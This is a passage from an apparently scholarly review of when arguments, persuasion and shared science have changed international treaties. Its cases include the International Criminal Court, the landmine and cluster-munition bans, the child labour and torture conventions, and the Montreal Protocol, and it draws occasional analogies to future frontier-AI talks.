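A dispute at a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty illustrates the first row. A diplomat from a nuclear-armed state lost the dispute once he seemed to be challenging the treaty's obligation to disarm. But in many of the cases, agreed norms mattered less than whether somebody used them. That somebody could be a knowledge broker (a body that several sides trust to say what is known about a problem) or a campaigner who linked the issue to a norm that governments had accepted elsewhere.

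The failed hypothesis had seemed obvious to many scholars, who expected reasons to matter for writing rules and bargaining to take over when there were costs to share. Ulbert and colleagues found that bargaining does take over when the parties divide the costs. Before that, however, the parties have to agree on what would be fair, and they can't settle this by trading. If they just split the difference over a principle of fairness, the dispute returns as soon as someone works out the shares. The argument is good, but the evidence for it is weaker than the firm verdict suggests. The team cites the global and EU climate talks, but it had dropped the EU talks as a case.

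The two best-supported hypotheses also call for some caution, because a researcher who already knows which speaker prevailed will easily find that the speaker was credible and that the argument fitted the listeners' beliefs. The team reduced this danger by describing what speakers did to make an argument fit, such as drawing an analogy with an earlier treaty or citing a principle already agreed. A stricter test would have experts rate the speakers and arguments before the outcome was known.

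None of the eight held without exception, and seven negotiations are too few to establish a general law. The team is more confident that arguing sometimes changes results. It finds its best evidence in the landmine, criminal court and child labour cases, where new facts and a new framing made agreement possible.

### Asking the negotiators

Surveys cover far more negotiators than case studies can. The political scientist Daniel Naurin used one to study the working groups of the EU Council, where national officials prepare their ministers' decisions.

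To separate arguing from friendly bargaining, in which people also give reasons, Naurin (2007), in *Safe Enough To Argue?*, proposed asking negotiators why they give reasons as well as whether they do. Suppose Arden's delegate explains that a three-day deadline is impossible because her agency has only four investigators. She could use the same words to convince Belmar that a longer deadline is right, or only to tell Belmar what she needs so that the two of them can find a trade that suits both.

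This is hard to reconcile with the view of Ulbert and colleagues that nobody can establish a diplomat's motives with certainty. People may well remember themselves as more reasonable than they were, so a survey probably overstates how much arguing goes on. Comparisons between groups are more reliable, because this bias distorts them only if it is stronger in one group than in another.

Naurin used a telephone survey from early 2006, the second in a series of seven. The interviewers tried to reach every member state's representative in eleven bodies, from the committees of ambassadors down to working parties on tax, farming and the environment. Across all seven surveys, which ran until January 2022, about 80% of representatives took part (1,567 of 1,947), according to *The Negotiations in the Council of the European Union Dataset* by Naurin, Johansson and colleagues (2022). That is a high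 rate for busy officials, so the results do not depend on a few keen respondents.

*Most Common When Least Important* (2009) reports that arguing is common in the working groups, especially in intergovernmental areas such as foreign policy, where each government keeps more control over the decision, and among the most powerful and best-connected participants. Naurin concluded that higher stakes and political pressure make negotiators less willing and less able to argue. He explains that people argue when they feel confident and in control, and bargain when they might be forced into something or have a lot to lose.

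The survey also shows that researchers who rely on a meeting's minutes can miss arguments made beforehand. In the policy areas where the EU's common institutions have more power, men were 8 percentage points more likely than women to argue during meetings, but women were 3 points more likely to argue beforehand. A researcher with only the minutes would have concluded that women argued less. Kaniok (2021) later studied the same working groups and also found that a state's power, its representatives' socialisation and the type of document under discussion affected how states communicated.

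Risse suggested that weak states have to argue harder than strong ones to win the same support. Naurin's results are consistent with this, because a weak state that would have to argue harder may still argue less often if it expects to lose. But they make it harder to treat the amount of arguing as a measure of its influence. Powerful states may argue most because they can fall back on other means if their reasons fail. If Naurin's results hold outside the EU, governments will argue least about strict limits on frontier AI, where the stakes are highest.

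### Germany and NATO in 1990

One of the most important concessions of the late Cold War shows how hard these methods can be to apply. In the spring of 1990, East and West Germany were about to unite. West Germany belonged to NATO, the Soviet Union still had more than 300,000 troops in East Germany, and Soviet leaders insisted that a united Germany could not simply join the western alliance.

The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, met the American president, George H. W. Bush, in Washington on 31 May. Bush pointed out that under the Helsinki Final Act, a declaration both countries had signed in 1975, every state had the right to choose its own alliances, and he suggested that this applied to Germany. Gorbachev agreed, to the visible dismay of some of his advisers. When the summit ended, Bush announced publicly that the two leaders agreed the matter was for the Germans to decide, and the Soviet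 side did not contradict him.

Risse thinks an argument persuaded Gorbachev here, in the middle of talks that were closer to bargaining. Much of the record fits this reading. Bush appealed to an external authority that Gorbachev had reason to respect, since the Soviet Union had signed the declaration and Gorbachev often spoke of a common European home. Gorbachev conceded the point explicitly and asked for nothing in return. His advisers' reaction suggests that he hadn't planned the concession. He also didn't retract it the next day, though he could have blamed a misunderstanding.

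The same events can also be read as a bargain that the Soviet Union struck from weakness. Its economy was failing and it urgently needed foreign credit. Its allies in eastern Europe had abandoned communism, and in March East German voters had backed parties that wanted rapid unification. Moscow could delay, but it could hardly have kept a united Germany out of NATO for long without using force. It also received financial help from West Germany, which had offered in May to guarantee a loan of 5 billion marks. In September, shortly before the final treaty, West Germany agreed to pay 12 billion marks and lend another 3 billion without interest, largely to cover the withdrawal and rehousing of Soviet troops. Gorbachev had also come to Washington wanting a trade agreement, and he got one the day after his concession. On this reading, the Helsinki principle only gave him a dignified way to accept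 an outcome he couldn't prevent.

The five signs do not show which of the two readings is right. The result favoured the stronger side, so the balance of power could explain it. Gorbachev conceded openly, but events outside the talks could explain that too. The timing of the money doesn't help either, because West Germany offered some before the concession and some afterwards.

Soviet weakness is a good explanation for why Gorbachev gave way at all, but a poor one for why he did so on that afternoon and in those words. A leader who was trading his consent would normally have secured the best terms before agreeing to the principle. Bush's argument therefore probably affected when and how Gorbachev conceded, and it may have made the concession easier to defend in Moscow. There is much less reason to think that it changed what Gorbachev wanted for Germany. Soviet papers from the weeks before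 the summit would be better evidence on this than anything the two leaders said in Washington. If those papers showed that Gorbachev had already decided to give way in return for financial credit, Risse's reading would be hard to maintain.

### Whose better argument?

Hanrieder argues that genuine persuasion can never be observed or known, even with better archives. She says scholars who explain a treaty by persuasion therefore rely on their own judgment of which argument was better. They tend to call it persuasion when a government accepts a human rights norm they admire, and to assume that something kept a government from listening when it rejects such a norm. In her view, seemingly neutral standards, such as asking which argument could apply to everybody, only hide that judgment.

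She also objects that this has led scholars who set out to study moral debate as open-ended, with norms themselves able to change, to treat it as a tool for getting states to comply with norms that somebody else has already defined. She advises researchers to stop asking which arguments are better and suggests studying how people successfully justify themselves in practice, including in ways that have little to do with rational discussion.

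The choice of cases partly supports her criticism. Most academics support banning landmines, ending the worst child labour and prosecuting war criminals, so a researcher may be too quick to attribute the success of these causes to good reasons. The five signs offer some protection against this bias, because a researcher can apply them without agreeing with the winning argument. A delegate who openly gives in to a claim has been persuaded even if the claim is false. If Belmar convinced Arden that accident reports mostly help attackers, and Arden abandoned a treaty that would have saved lives, a researcher would still have to call that persuasion. Studying persuasion in bad causes would be a good test of whether researchers can apply the signs impartially.

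The political theorist Jörke has a different objection, that this research neglects power. He argues that inequalities outside the room still affect negotiators, even when they seem to be persuading one another. He also argues that power shapes the discussion itself, drawing on the philosopher Michel Foucault, who held that power often works without threats, by shaping what people regard as normal or reasonable. In an AI negotiation, for instance, Arden might own all the laboratories that can test a frontier system. If the delegates agree to accept only laboratory results as evidence, Arden gains a great advantage without threatening anyone.

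Risse replies that anyone who suspects all reasoned debate of being disguised domination must explain how they can justify their own criticism, since they are offering reasons too. He adds that comparing actual talks with an ideal of equal discussion can show who has been excluded, and that well-designed institutions can give weak states a real chance of winning an argument. Ulbert and colleagues found powerful states moving towards weaker states' arguments in several of their cases.

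These are good answers to the claim that argument is nothing but power. They are less effective against Jörke's more modest point that power affects which arguments get heard, which the project's own findings support. Ulbert and colleagues report that how a negotiation is organised determines who takes part, and that knowledge is of little use to those who are excluded.

### A checklist for later cases

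A researcher rarely has enough evidence to answer all of these questions, and no single answer is decisive.

- What did the government want before the talks, according to documents written at the time?
- When its position changed, did its reasons change too, and did the new reasons respond to something another party had said?
- What threats, payments or outside events came at about the same time, and would they have been enough by themselves?
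- Did a negotiator openly concede a point, especially against instructions or to the surprise of colleagues?
- Do the parties give the same reasons for the result, including when they speak to their own publics?
- Did the government keep to its new position after the pressure or the payments had stopped?
- Who was absent, or had no means of producing the kind of evidence that counted?
- Would the researcher still call it persuasion if the other side had won?

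## When have moral and legal arguments changed treaties?

Between 1984 and 2008, governments agreed on an enforceable ban on torture, a permanent criminal court, bans on two kinds of weapon, and a convention against the worst forms of child labour. Each time, some governments accepted duties they had earlier resisted, and researchers have given moral and legal arguments much of the credit. The criminal court is among the most closely studied of these cases, and it is a hard test of such arguments because the United States spent years opposing it.

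### A stronger court than the first draft

The International Criminal Court tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity when national courts cannot or will not. A commission of legal experts at the United Nations drafted a statute for a weak version of this court in 1994. Only a state or the Security Council could start a case. States that joined could still choose which crimes, apart from genocide, the court could try. The court would also have needed the Council's permission to take up any conflict that the Council was already handling as a threat to peace, so any permanent member could have used its veto to block such a case.

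The United States and other permanent members of the Council wanted to keep most of the draft's limits on the court. A group of mostly small and middle-sized states, which called itself the Like-Minded Group, wanted a prosecutor who could open cases, jurisdiction that came automatically with membership, and a court that the Council could not block. The group grew from about a dozen members to around 60 by the summer of 1998, and it worked closely with a coalition of several hundred campaign groups.

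In *The Discursive Process of Legalization* (2009), the political scientist Nicole Deitelhoff argues that the group prevailed partly by changing where governments talked. From 1997, its members and the campaigners supplemented the formal sessions in New York with regional conferences, which she calls "islands of persuasion", where officials could question lawyers and activists with less pressure from the great powers. The governments of southern Africa, for example, declared in 1997 that they wanted a strong and independent court. They also insisted that it respect the equality of states, which would have been hard to reconcile with letting five countries block its work.

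Deitelhoff coded the positions that delegations stated in 1996 and 1998. These are the shares that favoured the stronger court on the three main disputes.

| Issue | 1996 | 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| A prosecutor able to open cases | 16% | 80% |
| Automatic jurisdiction over members | 28% | 73% |
| Independence from the Security Council | 54% | 47% |

The reasons delegates gave also changed. At first, they talked mostly about sovereignty and the consent of states. By 1998, many more were asking what a court would need to be impartial and effective.

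On 17 July 1998, at a conference in Rome, 120 states voted for the statute of the International Criminal Court, 7 voted against and 21 abstained. The prosecutor can open a case if a panel of judges agrees, and a state that joins accepts the court's jurisdiction. The Security Council can suspend a case for a year at a time, but only by passing a resolution, which any permanent member can veto. Under the 1994 draft, a single veto could have stopped a case.

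Delegates bargained in Rome as well. France obtained a clause that let a new member refuse the court's jurisdiction over war crimes for seven years. Ulbert and colleagues nevertheless found that arguments considerably influenced the court, and that they worked better in sessions the public could watch than in closed meetings. Ulbert and colleagues also report that American delegates behaved inconsistently and lost the other delegates' trust. Many observers consider this one of the main reasons the statute passed.

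### How much of the shift was persuasion?

The jump from 16% to 80% may partly reflect which states were sampled, because Deitelhoff's samples were small and did not contain the same states each time. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 4 of 25 delegations (16%) supported an independent prosecutor in 1996 and 48 of 60 (80%) did in 1998. If the 35 newcomers had all supported the idea from the start, support would have reached 65% without any delegation changing its mind, and only nine would have needed to do so to bring it to 80%. Deitelhoff also did the coding alone, so nobody checked how she classified vague statements. Her work is hard to repeat because most of the preparatory discussions left no minutes that identify who said what.

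The fall in support on the Security Council issue is a point in her favour. If the court's supporters had only become more numerous or more talkative, their share should have risen on all three issues. The exception suggests that delegates were judging the issues separately. But power would also explain it, since the permanent members had the most to lose on the Council's role.

Elections also explain part of the shift. Labour came to power in Britain in May 1997, and a left-wing government took office in France a month later. Britain then became the only permanent member of the Security Council to join the Like-Minded Group before the Rome conference. France gave its support at the conference, after it obtained its seven-year clause. The new ministers may well have listened to reasons that their predecessors had dismissed, but neither country is a clear example of a government changing its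 mind.

Many other governments had no settled view to change. In the years of drafting before Rome, states made an average of 13 recorded statements, but European states averaged 23 and African states fewer than three. Only six African states sat on the first UN committee that discussed the court. A member of the German delegation later said that campaign groups might have shaped the positions of small delegations. Arguments probably mattered a good deal here because they helped governments form a first opinion, which is easier than changing an old one.

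Thin participation also left some problems undiscussed. A 1997 American paper pointed out that the negotiators had not yet taken up amnesties, although some governments relied on them to end civil wars. Uganda later had trouble reconciling its amnesty for rebels with its duties to the court.

Statistical studies of which states joined the International Criminal Court point to influences outside the negotiations. In *Dependence Networks and the International Criminal Court*, Goodliffe, Hawkins and their co-authors used monthly data from 1998 to 2004 and found that a state's decision to sign and ratify depended strongly on its "dependence network", the other states that control resources it values. They measured these networks through trade, alliances and shared membership of international organisations. A government that followed its partners into the court may have feared for its trade, wanted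 their approval, or heard their arguments more often.

The difficulty of complying also mattered. *Ratification Patterns and the International Criminal Court* reports that democracies with little internal violence, which would find compliance easiest, were the most likely to ratify. Simmons and Danner (2010), in *Credible Commitments and the International Criminal Court*, argue that the governments of some more violent countries joined because the court could punish them, which made their promises to behave better more believable.

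All three studies concern decisions to join a finished treaty, so they cannot explain why delegates strengthened the text before 1998. Arguments deserve more credit for what the statute says than for how many states joined it. The great powers had a draft they found acceptable in 1994 and could threaten and offer more than their opponents could, but the other delegates still wrote a different treaty.

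### The American counter-arguments

The United States signed the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court in December 2000 but announced in May 2002 that it would not join. Its main legal objection was that the court could try citizens of a non-member for crimes committed in a member's territory. American officials said a treaty cannot bind a state that has not joined it. The court's supporters replied that any country may try a foreigner who commits a crime on its soil, and may pass that power to an international court.

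Adam Bower's *Arguing with law* (2014) follows this dispute through the Security Council. In June 2002, the United States proposed that countries give peacekeepers from other states immunity from arrest and prosecution. Nearly all the other delegations objected, partly because the wording would have shielded suspects from the existing tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, and the United States narrowed it. On 30 June, the United States vetoed an extension of the peacekeeping mission in Bosnia that 13 of the Council's 15 members supported. At an open meeting on 10 July, speakers representing 77 states opposed the American plan. Many made legal arguments, including that the Council should not rewrite a treaty that other states had negotiated.

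Two days later, the Council gave the United States part of what it wanted by asking the court not to pursue peacekeepers from non-member states for the next twelve months. The Council renewed the request in June 2003 by 12 votes to none, but France, Germany and Syria abstained, and only Pakistan explicitly endorsed the American position. In June 2004, weeks after photographs showed American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, the United States gave up seeking another renewal.

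Bower concludes that the court's defenders used legal arguments to narrow the exemption, and that the United States failed to make any lasting change in how states treat the court's jurisdiction. The second conclusion is well supported, but the veto did secure two years of protection, and later resolutions on Liberia, Darfur and Libya contain exemptions limited to those situations.

American diplomats also did better when they negotiated privately with one country at a time. They obtained promises from about a hundred governments not to hand Americans over to the International Criminal Court, and the United States cut military aid to some court members that refused. In *Who Keeps International Commitments and Why?* (2007), Judith Kelley found that governments that valued the court and the rule of law were more likely to refuse, even when refusing harmed their interests. The United States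 changed many governments' behavior but convinced very few that the court's jurisdiction was unlawful.

### Landmines and cluster munitions

Armies had long defended anti-personnel mines as militarily useful. As long as governments accepted this, the campaign for a ban forced them to choose between their soldiers' safety and that of civilians. In 1996, the International Committee of the Red Cross published *Anti-personnel Landmines: Friend or Foe?*, for which a retired British brigadier examined 26 conflicts. He found little evidence that mines had decided any of them, but plenty of evidence that mines had injured the troops who laid them. More than fifty officers from nineteen countries endorsed his conclusions.

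Ulbert and colleagues think this study broke the deadlock. A government that believed mines were only modestly useful could ban them without feeling that it was sacrificing security for humanitarian principle. The moral argument had been available for years, but it became much more effective once the factual obstacle was gone.

The campaign also needed a different place to negotiate. The UN talks on conventional weapons worked by consensus, so the military powers could block a ban, and the talks produced only modest restrictions in May 1996. That October, Canada invited governments to negotiate a complete ban separately and sign it within about a year. In December 1997, 122 governments signed. The United States had joined the final round of talks to ask for several changes, including an exception for Korea, and withdrew when the others refused.

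The change of forum makes the treaty weaker evidence of persuasion, because governments that disagreed could stay away. But it also gave campaign groups access to the talks, where they could present the issue as a humanitarian one. Few governments had favoured a total ban at the start of 1995, so many must have changed their positions before they arrived.

Even the United States, in 2014 under President Obama, announced that it would follow almost all of the mine ban's rules. Bower, in *Entrapping Gulliver*, attributes this to rhetorical entrapment by campaigners and American politicians, who drew officials into a long debate about the harm that mines do. President Trump cancelled the policy in 2020. President Biden restored most of it in 2022 but approved sending mines to Ukraine in November 2024. When officials change a policy to reduce criticism, as these apparently did, their successors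 can reverse it if they are willing to tolerate the criticism.

Cluster munitions scatter dozens or hundreds of small bombs. Some don't explode when they land and kill civilians later. The route to a ban was much the same as for landmines. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The United States Should Not Join the Convention on Cluster Munitions*, impatient governments and campaign groups left the UN talks in November 2006, and 94 states signed a separate treaty in December 2008. The United States stayed in the UN talks to negotiate restrictions instead of a ban.

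In the new talks, delegates started from a broad definition of cluster munitions and required any government that wanted to exempt a type of weapon to show that it was acceptable. Campaigners no longer had to prove that each type was harmful.

In March 2007, Britain gave up its older cluster munitions but kept a more modern type, the M85, whose bomblets were meant to destroy themselves if they failed to explode on impact. British officials defended the M85 by claiming a failure rate of about 1%. Investigators then examined places in Lebanon where Israel had fired M85 bomblets in 2006, and estimated that around 10% had failed. In May 2008, during the final talks in Dublin, Prime Minister Gordon Brown announced that Britain would give up all its cluster munitions.

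In *Rhetorical Entrapment and Normative Enticement* (2016), the political scientist Margarita Petrova argues that Britain's own distinction between acceptable and unacceptable weapons trapped it, and that the prospect of credit for leading the ban completed its shift to supporting one. Britain had rested its case on a failure rate, which its critics could check. The evidence does not show how far the facts convinced British ministers rather than embarrassed them. Petrova's *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development* (2019) argues that praise was also a large part of why both weapons bans spread quickly despite opposition from the United States, Russia and China.

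### The child labour convention

For years, members of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work, treated child labour as a result of poverty. On that view, it would disappear as countries grew richer, and a strict treaty would punish poor countries for being poor. Campaigners who called child labour a human rights violation had the moral advantage, but Ulbert and colleagues doubt that this would have been enough in an organisation concerned mainly with social and economic rights.

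The ILO's permanent staff changed the debate by presenting evidence that child labour also prolongs poverty, since children who work instead of learning tend to earn less as adults. This gave governments that cared only about development a reason to act before their countries became rich, without having to change their goals.

Delegates adopted the convention unanimously in June 1999. By August 2020, it had become the first ILO convention ratified by all 187 members.

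The convention had this success partly because it covers only the worst forms of child labour, such as slavery, prostitution and dangerous work, while an older convention of 1973 set a general minimum age. Exporters in poor countries also had to worry about losing American sales, because lawmakers in the United States had been proposing since the early 1990s to ban imports made by children.

The United States also bargained over the text. Ulbert and colleagues describe an American delegate who tried to explain to campaigners observing the talks why her country was pressing other states to change a passage on child soldiers. She said the Senate might otherwise reject the whole convention. She was using argument with the campaigners to justify bargaining with other states. The final text prohibits the forced recruitment of children for armed conflict, which let the American forces continue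 to accept volunteers aged 17.

Ratification has also not ended child labour. The ILO and UNICEF, the UN children's agency, estimate that it still involved 138 million children in 2024, down from 246 million in 2000. Economic growth and wider schooling would probably have reduced the number even without a treaty.

### Torture, and criticism from other governments

Sweden proposed a draft of the UN convention against torture in 1978, and the General Assembly adopted the convention in 1984. It exposes officials to prosecution abroad, because a state that has joined must extradite or prosecute any suspected torturer it finds on its territory, wherever the crime took place. Several governments thought this rule gave foreign courts too much power, and they had nothing obvious to gain by accepting it.

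In *Explaining Costly International Institutions* (2004), the political scientist Darren Hawkins attributes states' acceptance of a rule in the UN Convention against Torture to persuasion. The rule requires states to prosecute or extradite suspected torturers found on their territory. Hawkins thinks persuasion works best when a proposal fits norms that states already hold. States had agreed in 1970 to treat aircraft hijackers in much the same way, so a state that accepted the rule for hijackers needed a reason to reject it for torturers.

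Other causes also contributed. Argentina dropped its objections only after its military dictatorship fell in 1983. Some governments may have agreed because they did not expect anybody to use the rule. But British judges relied on the convention when they ruled that the former Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet could face extradition after British police arrested him in London in 1998.

Supporters had less success with inspection. They wanted to let a committee of experts investigate reports of systematic torture, but the Soviet Union and its allies resisted. The compromise lets a state opt out of such investigations when it joins, as China did in 1988. So governments that would no longer defend torture in principle could still keep investigators out.

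The United States joined the Convention against Torture in 1994. In *Shopping for international human rights conventions*, Hafner-Burton, Mansfield and Pevehouse connect this commitment to the country's existing constitutional ban on "cruel and unusual" punishments. But in 2002, lawyers in its Justice Department advised that only the most extreme pain counted as torture, though they did not question the ban on torture itself. Governments that cannot openly reject a norm can often still dispute what its words mean.

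Since 2008, UN member states have also reviewed one another's human rights records, with each state reviewed roughly once every five years. Any government can make recommendations, and the state under review announces which it accepts. States accept about three-quarters of them. Because each state hears from many others in the same session, researchers can compare how it responds to different governments.

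In *The relational politics of shame* (2018), Rochelle Terman and Erik Voeten found that governments criticize their strategic partners less harshly, but that a state is more likely to accept criticism from a partner than from a rival. This could reflect persuasion, since a critic who has reason to stay silent is more believable, or pressure, since a partner has more to withhold. Either way, a government that wants to influence a rival may do better to convince one of the rival's partners first.

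Accepting a recommendation is easy, so the acceptance rate mainly measures what states are willing to say. Some states are no longer willing to make even these statements. The United States, for example, did not attend its own review in November 2025.

### Which governments moved, and which have stayed

The three great military powers joined two of these five treaties.

| Treaty | Members | United States, Russia and China |
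|---|---|---|
| Torture convention (1984) | More than 170 | All joined |
| Landmine ban (1997) | About 160 | None joined |
| Criminal court (1998) | About 125 | None joined; the United States and Russia signed but later renounced any intention to join |
| Child labour convention (1999) | 187, the whole ILO | All joined |
| Cluster munitions ban (2008) | Just over 110 | None joined |

Moral arguments have had some influence on great powers. These states joined treaties whose burdens they could limit by opting out of investigations or adjusting the wording. They stayed out of those that would have exposed their soldiers to a court they did not control or taken away weapons their armies wanted. Arguments had the most effect on governments that were undecided, newly elected or not asked to give up much. The main exception among these cases is Britain, a major military power that gave up cluster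 munitions five years after using them in Iraq.

Some governments have since changed their minds again. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the landmine ban between December 2025 and February 2026 because they feared an attack by Russia. Ukraine had declared in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty's operation. Lithuania also left the cluster munitions ban in March 2025, the first country to do so.

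These five governments generally accept that mines maim civilians, but they now reject the claim that mines are of little use to a modern army. The campaigners of the 1990s won partly by making that factual claim, but the governments can point to the Russian minefields that slowed Ukraine's counter-offensive in 2023. They are also much more frightened than they were, and fear may have changed how they judge the evidence as well as how much risk they will take.

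States have left the International Criminal Court over cases it pursued. Burundi withdrew in 2017 and the Philippines in 2019, both after the prosecutor began examining killings there. Hungary gave notice in June 2025, two months after hosting Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu despite the court's warrant for his arrest. Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger announced in September 2025 that they would also leave. The United States sanctioned the prosecutor and several judges that year.

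A treaty can still do much good without the great powers if other states cause most of the harm. The landmine ban helped to end production and trade in dozens of countries, and the United States has hardly used anti-personnel mines since 1991. Frontier AI is different because American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the most capable systems. If the states that agree most readily moved the talks to a forum of their own, as happened with landmines, they could write a strict treaty quickly, but it would apply mainly to countries that do not build these systems.

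## When has shared science moved states on ozone and climate?

A treaty on the ozone layer would have been nearly useless without the countries that made the damaging chemicals, and almost all of them joined. Climate talks also need the largest polluters but have achieved much less, even though governments built a bigger scientific body to inform them. Comparing the two helps separate what shared evidence can do from what depends on technology and money.

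### What governments knew about ozone, and when

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet radiation that can cause skin cancer and damage crops. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, drift up to that height unchanged. Radiation breaks them apart there, and the chlorine they release destroys ozone in a chain reaction.

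This was still a theory when governments began negotiating limits in late 1986. Benedick (2005), who was the chief American negotiator, recalls in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* that thirty years of measurements had shown no significant loss of ozone over the middle latitudes. The models predicted no global loss for at least another twenty years at existing emissions. British scientists had reported in 1985 that springtime ozone over Antarctica was about 40% lower than in the 1960s, but most scientists treated this "ozone hole" as an anomaly that might have natural causes.

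| When | What scientists knew | What governments did |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 to 1981 | A theory that CFCs destroy ozone | The United States, Canada, Sweden and Norway banned most CFC spray cans; the European Community capped production capacity |
| 1985 | A seasonal hole over Antarctica, cause unknown | Signed the Vienna Convention, which promised research but no controls, shortly before news of the hole |
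| September 1987 | Models predicting future losses, but no proof | Signed the Montreal Protocol, under which richer countries would halve their CFC use by 1999 |
| March 1988 | Measured losses over the northern hemisphere, and strong evidence that CFCs caused the hole | The European Community agreed a year later to end CFC use by 2000 |
| June 1990 | Halving CFC use would leave the hole in place | Agreed in London to a full phase-out by 2000 and a fund for poorer countries |

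The twelve-member European Community was the main opponent of controls. Benedick's team once found an official Community instruction drafted on the letterhead of Atochem, a French CFC producer. West Germany changed its position first, and by the spring of 1987 it wanted to eliminate CFCs altogether.

The Community's position shifted partly because its presidency rotated. Haas (1992) explains in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* that a committee of the past, present and future holders of the presidency prepared the Community's position. Britain opposed deep cuts, and once its turn on the committee ended in mid-1987, the committee could propose stricter controls. Britain could still have blocked them in the full group of member states.

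Britain changed its position after an international panel published the measured ozone losses in March 1988. Margaret Thatcher, who had trained as a chemist, took up the issue that autumn and hosted a conference on CFCs in March 1989.

The best sign that evidence changed minds comes from a company, DuPont, the largest CFC producer. On 4 March 1988, its chairman told American senators that the science did not justify dramatic cuts. The Ozone Trends Panel announced its findings on 15 March, and on 24 March DuPont said it would stop making CFCs. Its factories and half-developed substitutes had not changed in those 20 days. DuPont may have acted more from fear of lawsuits than concern for ozone, but that fear also depended on the new evidence.

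India and China, by contrast, changed their positions because richer countries offered money. An Indian diplomat had told Benedick early on, "Rich man's problem – rich man's solution," and both countries stayed out of the 1987 treaty. In London in 1990, richer countries promised up to $240 million over three years to help poorer ones switch to CFC substitutes, with part of the money conditional on China and India joining. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. They had a strong argument about fairness, since rich countries had produced most of the CFCs, but they could also undo everyone else's cuts by building their own CFC factories.

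### Experts, arguments or substitutes?

Haas credits an "epistemic community", a network of experts who share beliefs about causes and want the same policy. Its members advised governments and companies, and sometimes took over the offices that made decisions. Above all, according to Haas, they influenced the United States and DuPont, which changed the situation for every other government and company.

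This explanation still allows for a good deal of pressure. If experts persuaded the United States, which then pressured Japan, science moved Japan only indirectly. American senators had proposed restricting imports from countries that did not control CFCs, and Benedick told them in May 1987 that their bills were helping him. The United States also had a selfish reason to act. Its environment agency estimated that, even if no other country acted, Americans would gain far more from fewer skin cancers than they would pay for substitutes. This put the United States in the same position as Arden when Arden restrains itself whatever Belmar does.

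The political scientist Karen Litfin tried to apply the theory of epistemic communities to ozone, but concluded that the evidence did not support it. As Parson (1997) recounts in *International Environmental Negotiations*, she argued that scientists did not fully agree and that their findings alone could not determine policy. To choose a policy, people also had to assume how fast CFC use would grow.

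The assumed growth rate of emissions mattered a great deal. Haas cites projections in which emissions growing at 2.5% a year did 90% more damage to health than emissions growing at 1.2%. Over the hundred years the models covered, annual emissions would increase about 3-fold at the lower rate and about 12-fold at the higher one. Chemists could not determine which rate was right, because it depended on how many people would buy refrigerators.

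In 1986, supporters of controls shifted attention from the small ozone losses expected at current emissions to the losses expected if emissions grew for decades, which let them argue for precaution. *The "New" Montreal Protocol and the Future of International Law for Protection* (Gallagher 1992) reports that the common CFCs and the related halons last 75 to 110 years in the atmosphere. A government that waited for proof would therefore have to live with the damage for generations. Negotiators in 1987 said they were ignoring the ozone hole because nobody had explained it, but Litfin argues that the hole still made cautious readings of the science easier to accept.

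Litfin also found that technically trained junior officials did much of the arguing, translating the science for ministers and shaping it to suit their aims. Her account of how people used the science is convincing, but she acknowledges that her approach cannot test rival explanations. For example, a government that had decided to act for commercial reasons might also have welcomed the language of precaution.

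Parson's own explanation gives more weight to institutions, according to the summary of his 2003 book in *Governing the invisible commons* (Epstein, Pérez and colleagues, 2014). Scientific assessments became authoritative enough to influence policy, experts from industry helped judge which substitutes would work, and governments could tighten the rules quickly as knowledge improved. This gave companies a reason to develop substitutes before the law required them.

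In the early 1980s, six different reports described the state of ozone science, and opponents of controls could point to the differences between them. Robert Watson, a NASA scientist, told Grundmann that this was why he pushed for a single international report (*Transnational Policy Networks and the Role of Advocacy Scientists*, 2002). About 150 scientists worked on it, and it ran to nearly 1,100 pages. Grundmann doubts that such reports drove the ozone agreement and gives more credit to public concern. In early 1987, American environmentalists campaigned so effectively in Britain that the British government asked the State Department to restrain them.

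Substitutes and money made the science easier to accept. A small number of companies made most CFCs, and Falkner (2005) points out in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* that ozone depletion could be solved mainly with technology. A company that expected to sell substitutes could support a ban on CFCs. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so a producer could not escape the rules by moving to one of them.

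The timing suggests that different explanations fit different stages of the ozone agreement. Governments agreed to halve CFC use before anyone had proved that CFCs were damaging the ozone layer, so proof cannot explain the 1987 treaty. Precaution, public pressure and the American position are more likely explanations. The move from halving to a complete ban came soon after the new measurements, and the evidence explains much of that change. Neither the evidence nor these earlier influences would have brought in China and India without the fund.

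### A treaty that could follow the evidence

By 1990, scientists could tell negotiators how far chlorine in the atmosphere had to fall. Its natural level was 0.6 parts per billion, and the Antarctic ozone hole had appeared once chlorine passed 2. The level was already 3 and rising. Holding it there would have made the hole permanent, so emissions had to fall far enough to bring chlorine back below 2. Litfin found that negotiators compared policies by their effect on chlorine because scientists agreed more about that effect than about the ozone losses that would follow.

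Parson (1998), in *The Montreal Protocol*, calls the treaty an adaptive regime, one whose members accept that they cannot know at the start everything they will need to do. In May 1989, the members endorsed four expert panels on science, environmental effects, technology and economics, according to *Assessment Panels of the Montreal Protocol*. The list of controlled chemicals eventually grew from 8 to more than 90. A country could accept modest cuts in 1987 without agreeing with the most pessimistic scientists, then reconsider when better measurements became available.

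Governments could instead have agreed in advance on a trigger, such as a certain loss of ozone, that would bring deep cuts into force. Negotiators considered this in the early 1980s. Parson objects that a country wanting to avoid its duties could always find experts to say the trigger had not been reached, and that better knowledge might show governments had picked the wrong trigger. Scientists took ten years to establish that global ozone was falling at all.

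Bargaining also favoured stricter rules. The British official Patrick Szell, whose account Parson reviews, noticed that supporters of stricter rules could open with extreme demands, then retreat and still gain something. Opponents could ask for nothing weaker than the status quo, which was itself awkward to defend in public. So a compromise halfway between the two sides always tightened controls, whoever had the better argument.

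### How governments approve climate science

In 1988, two UN agencies created the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), partly in the hope of repeating the success on ozone. Benedick had suggested such a body the year before because he thought a larger and more diverse group of scientists would be more credible. Some Reagan administration officials who usually opposed environmental rules also liked the idea, because they expected it to give governments more control over the science.

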